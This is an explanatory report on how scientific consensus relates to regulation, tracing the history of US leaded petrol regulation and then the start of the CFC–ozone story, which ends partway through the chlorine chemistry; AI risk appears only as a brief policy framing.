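# Scientific consensus on hazards before and after regulation: leaded fuel, ozone, acid rain and AI risk

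## Hazard, consensus and regulation: what the question asks

In the last decades of the twentieth century, governments regulated three environmental hazards: lead in petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators), and the sulphur and nitrogen emissions that cause acid rain. In each case, opponents of regulation argued that the science was unsettled and that governments should wait for the experts to agree. Whether governments did wait, and whether waiting would have produced agreement, are historical questions. Answering them requires some definitions first, because much of the argument comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

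A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk also takes into account how likely and how large the harm is. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard on a high shelf as on a nursery floor, but the risk is greater on the floor. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) changed the title of its review series in 2019 to reflect this distinction, from evaluating carcinogenic "risks" to identifying carcinogenic "hazards". In the preamble to *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), a volume on two industrial chemicals, IARC explains that it will identify a hazard even where the risk looks low, because low-level exposure may be widespread and exposure levels in many populations are unknown.

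Regulation means a legally binding rule by which a public authority restricts an activity or attaches conditions to it. Examples include a ban, a limit on grams of lead per litre of fuel, and a duty to test a product before sale. Some rules also produce data on the hazard, because they require reporting or testing, or because they change people's exposure enough for researchers to measure the effects. These are called evidence-producing rules below.

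### Consensus on which claim?

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, argues that no single percentage marks how broad the agreement must be. A split of 51 to 49 is only a majority, but requiring unanimity would exclude cases that almost everyone counts as consensus, such as the reported 97 per cent agreement on human-caused global warming. Consensus can therefore coexist with dissenters, experts who publicly reject a finding that most of their colleagues accept. Miller makes the same point in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, noting that there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few scientists deny it.

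The words "on a stated claim" matter more than the percentage. Pielke (2006), in *On the Value of “Consensus”*, granted that scientists had a consensus on climate change and then asked what exactly they agreed on. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, meaning a chance of roughly 66 to 90 per cent. Is a scientist who puts the chance at 55 per cent, or at 95, outside the consensus? In Pielke's experience, five IPCC contributors would give five different answers.

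Dellsén describes such cases as ones in which experts share a probability, meaning that nearly all of them put the chance of something within a narrow band around some number. If that number were 50 per cent for a given harm, the experts would agree closely about the odds, but there would be no consensus that the harm is real or that it is not.

Disputes over a suspected hazard usually mix five questions, and experts can agree on some while they disagree on others:

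1. Can it cause harm?
2. Is exposure or change occurring?
3. Is harm occurring because of it?
4. How large is the harm?
5. Would a given control reduce it at acceptable cost?

Tervalene is an invented solvent that factories use to clean metal parts. Rats that swallow large doses develop kidney disease. One in ten workers also developed it at a plant where a leak raised the level of tervalene in the drinking water to 1,000 units. Every toxicologist accepts that tervalene can damage kidneys. Chemists have also found about one unit of it in the water supply of three million people, and nobody disputes the measurements.

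Kidney disease is slightly more common in the affected towns, but people there are also older, and epidemiologists disagree about whether age or tervalene explains the difference. Estimates of the harm also differ. One group assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the one-in-ten risk, or one in ten thousand. That would mean 300 cases among three million people. Another group thinks that kidneys clear small doses without injury, and estimates zero cases. Both estimates fit the high-dose data equally well, and age confounds the town figures too much to show which is right.

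The experts also disagree about controls, but the sides are different. An engineer who accepts the estimate of 300 cases opposes a ban because the only substitute catches fire easily. A colleague who suspects that the true number is zero would still fit a cheap filter to the factory drains as a precaution. Deciding whether a risk is "acceptable" also requires a value judgement, which experiments can't settle.

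Suppose a minister now asks whether there is a scientific consensus on tervalene. A campaigner can truthfully say yes while the manufacturer says no, because they may be referring to different claims. The minister needs to ask about each claim separately to get a useful answer.

### Two accounts of how agreement and rules are related

The advice to wait for agreement rests on what scholars call the linear model, the view that science first reaches consensus and policy then follows from it. Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, cites Vannevar Bush's 1945 report on American research policy, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, as a source for the model. Grundmann writes that anyone who holds it must assume that knowledge is unambiguous, that people can apply it more or less directly, and that the results will be useful. Some people think the model describes how governments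 behave, while others think governments should follow it and treat ignorance, vested interests or missing data as barriers to remove. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) come close to the model in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief, when they write that consensus "provides a stable foundation for policymaking".

People on opposite sides of a dispute can both expect a scientific answer to settle the policy. Grundmann quotes Al Gore, who wanted more climate research to remove the remaining uncertainty and so build political support for action. Opponents of carbon controls read the evidence very differently from Gore, but they also insisted on scientific proof before any controls.

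The rival view is that rules, research and agreement shape one another. Sheila Jasanoff and others in science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and institutions work, developed this view and called it "co-production". Its boldest version holds that no scientific knowledge exists apart from society and politics, and it is hard to see what historical record could refute that. A more modest version is easier to check. Officials decide which questions to fund, and rules oblige companies to measure things they had no reason to measure before. When a limit lowers exposure, researchers can see whether illness falls too. A firm with a substitute to sell may lose interest in contesting the evidence. Grundmann's leading case is ozone, where he argues that governments acted without scientific proof.

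If the linear model is right, the records should show experts agreeing that harm was occurring and roughly how much, then legislators citing that agreement, then a rule. There should be no rule where experts stayed divided, and countries with the same studies should have acted at about the same time. If the rival view is right, the records should show rules being adopted while experts still disagreed about the harm or its size. The findings that later persuaded the doubters should have come, at least partly, from monitoring that the rule required or from the drop in exposure that it caused.

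Whether scientific agreement came before or after a rule is weak evidence by itself that one caused the other. Research continues whether or not a government acts, so agreement that follows a rule may not result from it. A better test is whether experts changed their minds because of data that would not have existed without the rule. A third factor, such as a cheap substitute or a visible disaster, may also have sped up both the agreement and the rule. Mixed results also seem likely. Experts may agree years before a rule that a substance can do harm, but agree only years afterward on how much. People who think agreement comes first and people who think regulation does could then both cite the case, unless they specify which claim they mean.

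Forest policy is hard to classify as evidence for or against the linear model. Grundmann cites Dimitrov's finding that governments agreed that forests were degrading at an unsustainable rate but repeatedly failed to negotiate a binding treaty. This seems to count against the linear model, since agreement did not lead to regulation. But Dimitrov attributed part of the failure to missing knowledge about the effects of deforestation across borders, which fits the model. Grundmann doubts that better knowledge would have brought about a treaty, because governments that oppose one can also use new findings to argue against it.

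If rules help to produce agreement, readers may fairly ask how far to trust it. Miller distinguishes consensus that reflects knowledge from mere agreement. He imagines a field in which every study finds that passive smoking does not raise the chance of lung cancer, and tobacco companies paid for all of them. The studies could be of several kinds and look sound, yet their conclusion could easily be false. He would trust a consensus more when the experts mean the same thing by their terms, when different methods support the same conclusion, and when the people who agree have different employers, politics and interests. By that standard, agreement deserves trust if it grew out of new measurements made under a rule, but not if it grew because doubters lost their funding. A survey of opinion could show the same result in both cases.

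### What an assessment is for

Officials usually learn what experts think by commissioning an assessment rather than by reading journals. An assessment is an organised expert judgement of existing research, made for people who must decide. The experts appointed to write or approve it form an assessment panel. They weigh existing findings and say how far these support an answer to the question they were given, whereas new research adds observations or experiments. The same scientists are needed for both, and the National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a review for the United States government, warned that the growing number of assessments was taking scientists' time away from producing new results.

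At IARC, for example, staff search the literature and recruit experts on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals and biological mechanisms, screening each for conflicts of interest. The experts meet for about eight days, first in subgroups and then together, and try to reach a consensus evaluation. They generally consider only studies that a journal has published or accepted. A specialist with a conflict of interest may join the discussion but not the evaluation. The panel evaluates whether an agent can cause cancer, not how many cases it causes or whether a ban would be worthwhile, and IARC leaves recommendations about regulation to governments. On other kinds of panels, members who cannot accept the findings sometimes publish a signed minority statement explaining where they disagree.

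People usually expect an assessment to be credible, relevant to the decision (the literature calls this "salience") and legitimate in the eyes of those affected. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) introduces these qualities with the example of one scientist advising one official. If the scientist doesn't know what the official has to decide, the advice will be sound but irrelevant. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must judge which of them is credible. Once there are more officials with different interests, legitimacy matters too, because each will want to know whether the process was fair and took their concerns into account.

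Scientists have traditionally worried most about credibility, but Cash and colleagues found that a serious lack of salience, credibility or legitimacy can each make an assessment ineffective. The organisers of the 1995 Global Biodiversity Assessment asked questions that interested scientists, and the governments it was meant for largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few scientists from those countries.

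The three qualities can also conflict. When officials help to frame the questions, the answers become more useful, but outsiders may suspect political influence. The National Research Council described this problem in the United States climate programme, where senior officials had to approve each assessment and sceptics wondered whether the users controlled the conclusions as well as the questions. The programme posted the text from before and after government review so that anyone could trace the changes. Organisers of an earlier American assessment had tried working in stages, with regional groups of affected people helping to set the agenda and selected experts then doing the analysis.

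Visible disagreement damages credibility, and Cash and colleagues note that opponents of an assessment's implications will emphasize it. Panels therefore have a reason to look more united than they are. Miller reports the philosopher John Beatty's argument that experts sometimes hide their differences to protect their reputations and public trust in science. A historian dating a consensus from a panel's report has to allow for hidden disagreement and look for what the members said elsewhere.

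The question is pressing for artificial intelligence because the abilities of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, change faster than researchers can gather evidence about their effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments risk making bad rules if they act early and allowing preventable harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

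## Leaded petrol in the United States, 1921 to 1996

In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking happens when fuel explodes before the piston has fully compressed it, which limits an engine's power and efficiency. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it. They called the product "ethyl" and kept the word "lead" off the label.

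Physicians had described lead poisoning as early as Roman times, and everyone accepted that lead can cause harm. People disagreed about whether the public would absorb much lead from car exhausts, and whether that would make them ill. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes the official response. One senior officer wanted the Service to run experiments, but the director of the relevant division objected that these might take a year and suggested relying on industry for data. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the General Motors research, replied that the company had no experimental data but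 expected the average street to be almost free of lead.

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to investigate leaded petrol. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation obtained the right to approve them.

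Between 26 and 30 October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Reporters later found more than 300 cases at a DuPont plant that workers called "the House of the Butterflies", because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there. New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities and states banned leaded petrol.

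The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal experiments showed no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, who edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, wanted a new investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion". The deaths did not show whether leaded petrol endangered the public, because the workers had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead, while the public would breathe the exhaust of petrol that contained very little of it.

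### The 1925 conference and Kehoe's rule

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming brought industry, labour and public health experts together for a one-day conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the most prominent critic, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, place this warning at the conference, while *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates it to a speech a month earlier.

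Henderson had a forecast but no measurements. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from studies they had paid for. Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired to study the hazards in its plants, used this to argue for continued sales. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, distribution would stop "from that moment". But he said that a product so valuable to motorists should not be given up on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of “Show Me the Data”*, credits the historian Alan Loeb with later naming this argument the "Kehoe rule".

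In practice, the rule let companies sell leaded petrol for as long as nobody knew whether it was harmful, even though a demand for facts sounds neutral. Slow poisoning takes years to appear, so the proof Kehoe asked for could exist only after the public had breathed the exhaust for a long time. As Nriagu points out, the companies benefited either way, because if the fuel was safe they had been right to sell it, and if it wasn't they could keep selling it until somebody proved the harm.

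A New York physician at the conference proposed the opposite rule, that leaded petrol should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. But no experiment can show that a substance is harmless to everyone at every dose. J. F. Cole made this objection for the lead industry's side as late as 1975, complaining that critics who demanded proof of safety never defined "proof". The two rules differ in who bears the risk while the evidence is incomplete.

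The conference ended with a compromise. Participants asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven recognised authorities to report on the hazard, if possible by 1 January 1926. They also insisted that the investigation use only public money.

### What the 1926 study could not detect

Cumming's panel included the dean of Harvard's medical school and professors of physiology, pharmacology, chemistry and public health. It first met on 15 June 1925 and signed its findings seven months later. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) explains that the deadline left no time to expose volunteers and follow them. The investigators instead looked for people who had already been using the fuel, and found them in south-western Ohio, where it had first come into general use.

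The investigators examined 252 men in five groups:

| Group | Number of men | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using ordinary petrol |
| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded petrol |
| C | 21 | Garage workers and fuel handlers, ordinary petrol |
| D | 57 | Garage workers and fuel handlers, leaded petrol |
| E | 61 | Workers with a known industrial lead hazard |

Groups A and C were controls. Group E, men who had certainly been exposed to lead, served as a check on the method. If the examinations found no signs of lead in these men, a negative result in the drivers would mean little. The investigators took medical histories, measured the men's wrist and finger strength, looked for the speckled red blood cells that lead can cause, and analysed faeces for lead.

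This was a careful design for finding early lead poisoning in working men, but it could reveal little about the wider public. It included no women or children. The drivers in group B had used leaded petrol since July 1923 at the earliest, so nobody had been exposed to it for more than about two and a half years. The groups were also small. If leaded petrol had made one driver in a hundred ill, there would still have been about a 46 per cent chance of finding no cases in a group of 77.

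Another weakness of the controls was that groups A and B both drove around Dayton, where leaded petrol was in use, so they breathed much of the same street air. Comparing them could show whether filling one's own car with leaded petrol made a difference, but not whether everyone in the city was absorbing lead from traffic.

The panel concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It did not call the fuel safe. It reported that the men had stored slight amounts of lead, that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people, and that conditions could be very different once use became widespread. It asked for the research to continue. A second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926, and sales resumed that June. According to Nriagu, newspapers widely reported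 the outcome as a finding that the fuel was safe.

### Forty years of industry research

The Public Health Service did not fund the research that the panel had asked for. Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues did it instead, at the industry's expense, in *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* (1928). Kehoe became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped his laboratory, financed most of his research, and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year from the university. He told a Senate committee in 1966 that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population.

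This left almost no one able to produce the evidence his rule required. A critic needed measurements from many people over many years, and the only organisation paying for such work was the one selling the product. Some researchers also needed a sponsor's permission to publish.

Kehoe's studies led him to think that lead was a normal part of the human body. He had found it in the blood of Dayton plant workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated factory, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that the villagers' glazed dishes contained lead, so neither group could show how much lead an uncontaminated body contains.

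Kehoe also argued that the body excretes lead as fast as it takes it in, and that poisoning occurs only above a threshold. He put the threshold for young children at 80 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per decilitre (tenth of a litre) of blood. Doctors now measure blood lead in this unit, and the figures below use it too. Older measurements per 100 grams of blood are close enough to compare.

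### Patterson's comparison

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to date the Earth when he found that lead from the air, the water and his own reagents kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified supplies, which let him measure amounts of lead too small for other laboratories to distinguish from their own contamination.

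In a 1965 paper, Patterson distinguished between typical and natural levels of lead, both of which Kehoe had called "normal". A typical level is what most people have, and a natural level is what they would have without mining, smelting and leaded fuel. From geochemical evidence, Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He put the natural concentration in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with more than 1 in cities, about 2,000 times as much. Later work on Greenland ice and ancient human remains supported the view that modern levels came from industry.

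Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, partly because he thought it would expose Patterson's ignorance of biology. In his letter, he conceded that people had altered their internal chemistry and asked whether the body could adapt. He thought it could adapt to lead. Patterson replied in effect that a few thousand years was far too short for humans to have evolved a tolerance.

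Patterson's figures showed how much exposure to lead had increased, which refuted the argument that modern levels were harmless because they were natural. They did not show that those levels were making people ill. Patterson believed that they were, because he expected damage to increase gradually with dose instead of starting at a threshold, but in 1965 he had no studies of children that could test this.

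Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart at Senate hearings in June 1966. Kehoe told Senator Edmund Muskie that there was "not the slightest evidence" that drivers and traffic policemen were taking in more lead than in 1937. Patterson cited federal measurements showing that lead was rising in the air of Cincinnati, Kehoe's own city. Surgeon General William Stewart also told the committee that low doses might harm children and pregnant women.

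Official assessments did not immediately adopt Patterson's view. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned a review from the National Academy of Sciences. Needleman reports that the review panel left Patterson out, used Kehoe as a consultant, and had a DuPont scientist draft two important sections. The 1972 review found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead, at the concentrations common in most places, raised blood lead. Needleman admired Patterson and later opposed the industry himself, but the panel's use of company scientists also drew protests at the time. The Academy appointed Patterson to its next lead panel, whose 1980 report included his dissent as a separate chapter.

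### Two rules in 1973

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA control a fuel additive if its exhaust products would significantly impair a car's emission controls or if they "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA used each ground for a different rule.

The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rule on leaded petrol in January 1973, requiring service stations to offer unleaded petrol. New cars were about to get catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gases, and lead ruins them. Unleaded petrol could contain no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, while leaded petrol could contain as much as 4 grams. Because the rule was meant to protect the converters, its justification did not depend on whether lead in exhaust made people ill. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1974.

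The second rule, issued in November 1973, cut the lead in petrol to protect health. Refiners had to lower the average lead content across all their petrol in steps, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the rule as newly hired EPA staff. Opponents told them the rule was unnecessary because cars with converters would gradually replace those without. Bridbord and Hanson answered that older cars would emit lead for years and that a future engine might meet the emission limits while still burning leaded fuel.

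The EPA changed its scientific argument for the health rule before the rule was final. In February 1972 it proposed keeping airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre, relying on an equation that related lead in air to lead in blood. Critics showed that the underlying studies had not controlled for lead from other sources. The agency then published seven questions for scientists, including one about how much danger lead in dust posed to children. In January 1973 it dropped the air threshold and argued that petrol added to a total burden of lead that was already too high in many people. The final version gave particular weight to children who swallowed contaminated dust.

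The EPA did not base its case on Patterson's work. Bridbord and Hanson write that his figures were hard to connect to a particular amount of lead in petrol, and that a successful attack on such a prominent study could have defeated the whole rule.

Much of the opposition came from inside the government. The White House science office said the medical evidence did not support the proposal, and the Commerce Department called it largely conjectural. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some of these critics worried that a campaign against leaded petrol would divert money from removing lead paint, which caused most of the severe poisoning in children. Bridbord and Hanson also suspected that the health department resented the EPA for taking over some of its staff and duties. The rule survived after John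 Sawhill, a senior budget official, supported it and an environmental group won a court order giving the EPA 30 days to decide.

### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Makers of lead additives and an association of refiners sued. A three-judge panel heard the case in September 1974 and set the health rule aside by two to one that December. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975) sets out the panel's reasoning. Judge Malcolm Wilkey held that the EPA had to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard. He saw no way to establish future harm without evidence of past harm.

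The panel also criticized the main studies individually. It objected that one had a single subject, that the EPA had quoted another out of context, and that a third used lead particles of a different size from those in exhaust. The fourth found more lead in the blood of New Jersey residents who lived near a highway, but the panel dismissed this finding as only a correlation. Judge J. Skelly Wright, dissenting, compared that objection to the tobacco industry's response to the statistics on lung cancer.

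All nine judges of the court then reheard the case, and in March 1976 they upheld the rule by five votes to four. Wright wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). His reading of "will endanger" had several parts:

- To endanger people is to threaten them with harm, so the EPA could act before anyone had proved that harm had occurred. It needed to find a "significant risk of harm".
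- How likely the harm must be depends on how bad it would be. A small chance of a grave injury can justify a rule, and so can a larger chance of a lesser one.
- The agency could count petrol together with other sources of lead. If air and food each contributed 30 to a person's blood lead, the total of 60 would be dangerous even though neither source was dangerous alone.
- Where proof was unavailable, the EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete data and conflicting studies, as long as it explained them rationally. It could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

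The court then asked whether the evidence gave the EPA a rational basis. The companies had conceded that lead in air contributes to lead in blood, but still disputed how much. In one experiment, prisoners breathed air containing 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, about twice the level in the most polluted cities. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks. In another, a man lived in a controlled ward for 160 days and ate food containing labelled lead isotopes, so that researchers could distinguish the lead he ate from the lead he inhaled. At an air level common in large cities, 28 per cent of the lead in his blood came from the air.

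The companies objected that the prisoners had never reached 40, the level above which the EPA thought it prudent to prevent exposure. Wright answered that the prisoners had breathed the lead for weeks, while the public would breathe it for a lifetime. He also thought the panel had been wrong to look for a decisive study, since many inconclusive studies with similar results can together support a conclusion. But he wrote that, with more than 10,000 pages of conflicting evidence, the court might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate.

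Wilkey's dissent raised strong procedural objections. The EPA published its final health document on the same day as the rule, and the document relied on studies that had not been in the earlier versions. At least 218 people and organisations had commented earlier, but Wilkey found only one substantive critique of the final document's draft. None of the government scientists who had attacked the first two versions had commented on the third. The majority replied that the new studies had been available in public files. Wilkey thought this was useless unless people knew which of the many studies the agency meant to rely on. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who voted with the majority, also criticised the record and said he would ordinarily have sent such a case back to the agency.

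The dissent's scientific criticism was also strong, particularly on adults. The Seven Cities study, which the EPA had partly sponsored, tested 1,935 people and found at most three with blood lead of 40 or more. The EPA had discounted the study's comparisons between cities because the researchers had not controlled for lead in food, but some of the studies that the agency preferred had not controlled for it either. The majority answered that diets vary less within a metropolitan area than between metropolitan areas. Wilkey found it absurd to assume that people in wealthy Scarsdale and in Harlem ate alike.

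His argument was weaker when he demanded a proven chain of causation from petrol to a hazardous level of lead in the blood. People absorb lead from many sources, researchers could not ethically poison volunteers to measure the effect, and there was no unexposed population for comparison. Under his standard, the EPA would probably have had to wait for the kind of harm that the law required it to prevent. Judge George MacKinnon, who also dissented, accepted that the law was precautionary but wanted a firmer factual basis for the rule, and would have sent it back for public comment.

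The health rule took effect in 1976, after the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. Opinion in the health department had already begun to shift. In 1975 one of its committees asked for a review of lead from car exhaust, and the reviewers went on to recommend phasing it out. They had new research to consider, including work that scientists had presented at a 1973 conference, which the EPA helped to organise while preparing the rule.

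### Children's teeth and the national blood survey

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, supplied some of the missing evidence on children. He measured lead in baby teeth, which store it for years, because blood mainly reflects recent exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues published a study of schoolchildren from two towns near Boston in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead, none of whom had obvious symptoms of poisoning. The high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1, against 106.6 in the low-lead group. Teachers also rated 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and they reported distraction and other classroom problems more often in children with more tooth lead.

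A difference of four and a half points would be hard to notice in one child but would matter across a population. The study was observational, and poorer families tend to have both more lead in their homes and fewer educational advantages. Needleman's team examined 39 other variables, including the parents' education and IQ, and concluded that none explained the result. Critics, including the psychologist Claire Ernhart, argued that the adjustments were inadequate and questioned how the team had chosen which children to exclude from the analysis. In 1983 a committee advising the EPA concluded that the study neither supported nor refuted the claim that low levels of lead harm children's minds. Needleman reanalysed the data, found the association again, and persuaded the agency to reverse that judgement.

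In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had examined his data as expert witnesses for companies in a lawsuit over lead waste. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared him of misconduct in 1992 but criticised the paper's account of how he had selected the children. He later published a correction. By then the argument that lead harms children at low doses no longer depended on his study, because other groups had followed children from birth and found similar effects.

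The second important piece of evidence was a national health survey that measured lead in the blood of 9,933 people aged six months to 74 years between February 1976 and February 1980. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average had fallen by 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. The amount of lead in petrol fell over the same four years, and the two declines matched closely. Blood lead fell in both sexes, in Black and white Americans, and in adults as well as children. Reduced exposure to paint chips could not easily explain that pattern, because it is mostly young children who eat them.

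The industry's experts objected that the survey teams had moved from town to town, so the later samples came from different places. They also suggested that laboratory measurements might have drifted. Other sources of lead, such as the solder in food cans, were also declining. Statisticians who reviewed the survey for the EPA accepted that the decline in blood lead was real and that it correlated with lead in petrol. Joel Schwartz, an analyst at the agency, strengthened the case by showing that blood lead also rose and fell with seasonal petrol sales. A steady decline in lead from food cans would not produce that pattern.

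Regulation helped to create this evidence by changing the whole country's exposure to lead during the survey. Lead would have declined somewhat even without the health rule, because new cars needed unleaded petrol for their catalytic converters, and the survey cannot separate the effects of the two rules. Neither rule led to the survey, which included lead because Kathryn Mahaffey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, had asked for it.

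### From relaxing the limits to tightening them

The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, put the lead limits on a list of rules to reconsider. In February 1982 the EPA proposed to relax them, which would have helped small refiners in particular. Paediatricians and public health officials objected, and they could now point to the survey, which suggested that more lead in petrol would mean more lead in people. In October the agency instead tightened the rules, setting a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. The old limit had applied to the average of all petrol, so as sales of unleaded grew, refiners had been able to put more lead into each leaded gallon.

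Schwartz and his colleagues then calculated what a much deeper cut would cost and achieve. They used the survey to predict how far blood lead would fall, and estimated the savings on medical care and remedial schooling for children. They also counted savings for motorists, because lead deposits corrode engines and exhaust systems. Many drivers were still putting the cheaper leaded fuel into cars with converters, which ruined the converters and increased other pollution. For 1986, the analysis published in February 1985 gave these figures in 1983 dollars:

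| Effect of the tighter limit | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |

The blood-pressure estimate was by far the largest, but the EPA did not rely on it because it was also the newest and most disputed. Without it, benefits still exceeded costs by about 1.3 billion dollars. Maintenance and fuel savings alone came to 1.1 billion dollars, enough to justify the rule's cost even to someone who rejected all of the health evidence. The concern about adults proved well founded. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists premature deaths from cardiovascular disease among the harms that leaded petrol caused.

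In March 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per leaded gallon to 0.5 by July and to 0.1 by January 1986, a 91 per cent reduction in under a year. Three years earlier the agency had proposed loosening the limits. In 1990 Congress prohibited leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996.

### The falling level of concern

As blood lead declined, health officials also lowered the level they considered worrying in a child. The Public Health Service had set it at 40 micrograms per deciliter by the early 1970s. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) lowered it to 30 in 1975, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991.

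Better studies explain part of this change, but Bridbord and Hanson argue that researchers could not have identified the effects of such low levels before the phase-out began. Virtually every American child then had blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre, so there were hardly any children with lower levels for comparison. Between the surveys of 1976–80 and 1999–2002, the share of children aged one to five above that level fell by 98 per cent. Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of this fall to the reduction of lead in petrol, and some to less lead in paint and food.

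In 2012 the CDC replaced its level of concern with a reference value, which marks the 2.5 per cent of young children with the most lead in their blood. It began at 5 micrograms per decilitre and fell to 3.5 in October 2021. Doctors use it to identify children with unusually high exposure. It does not imply that lower levels are safe, since researchers have found no threshold below which lead does not harm the developing brain. The 2021 value is less than a tenth of the 40 that the EPA had to defend in court as a reasonable warning level.

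## CFCs from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1987

Thomas Midgley, who led General Motors' research on leaded petrol, also helped to develop the first CFC refrigerants around 1930. CFCs do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and over the following decades manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. Lead was a known poison when it was added to petrol, but nobody suspected CFCs of causing harm for more than forty years. Any harm would come indirectly, through their effect on ozone high above the ground.

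Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up. This ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that losing 5 per cent of the ozone would let about 10 per cent more ultraviolet through. It also cited an American estimate that each 1 per cent loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer.

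### How chlorine destroys ozone

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a calculation of where CFCs end up. The air held about as much CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, as factories had ever made, so nothing near the ground seemed to be removing them. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them apart. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years. In that time the molecules drift up to the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet radiation splits off chlorine atoms.

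A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

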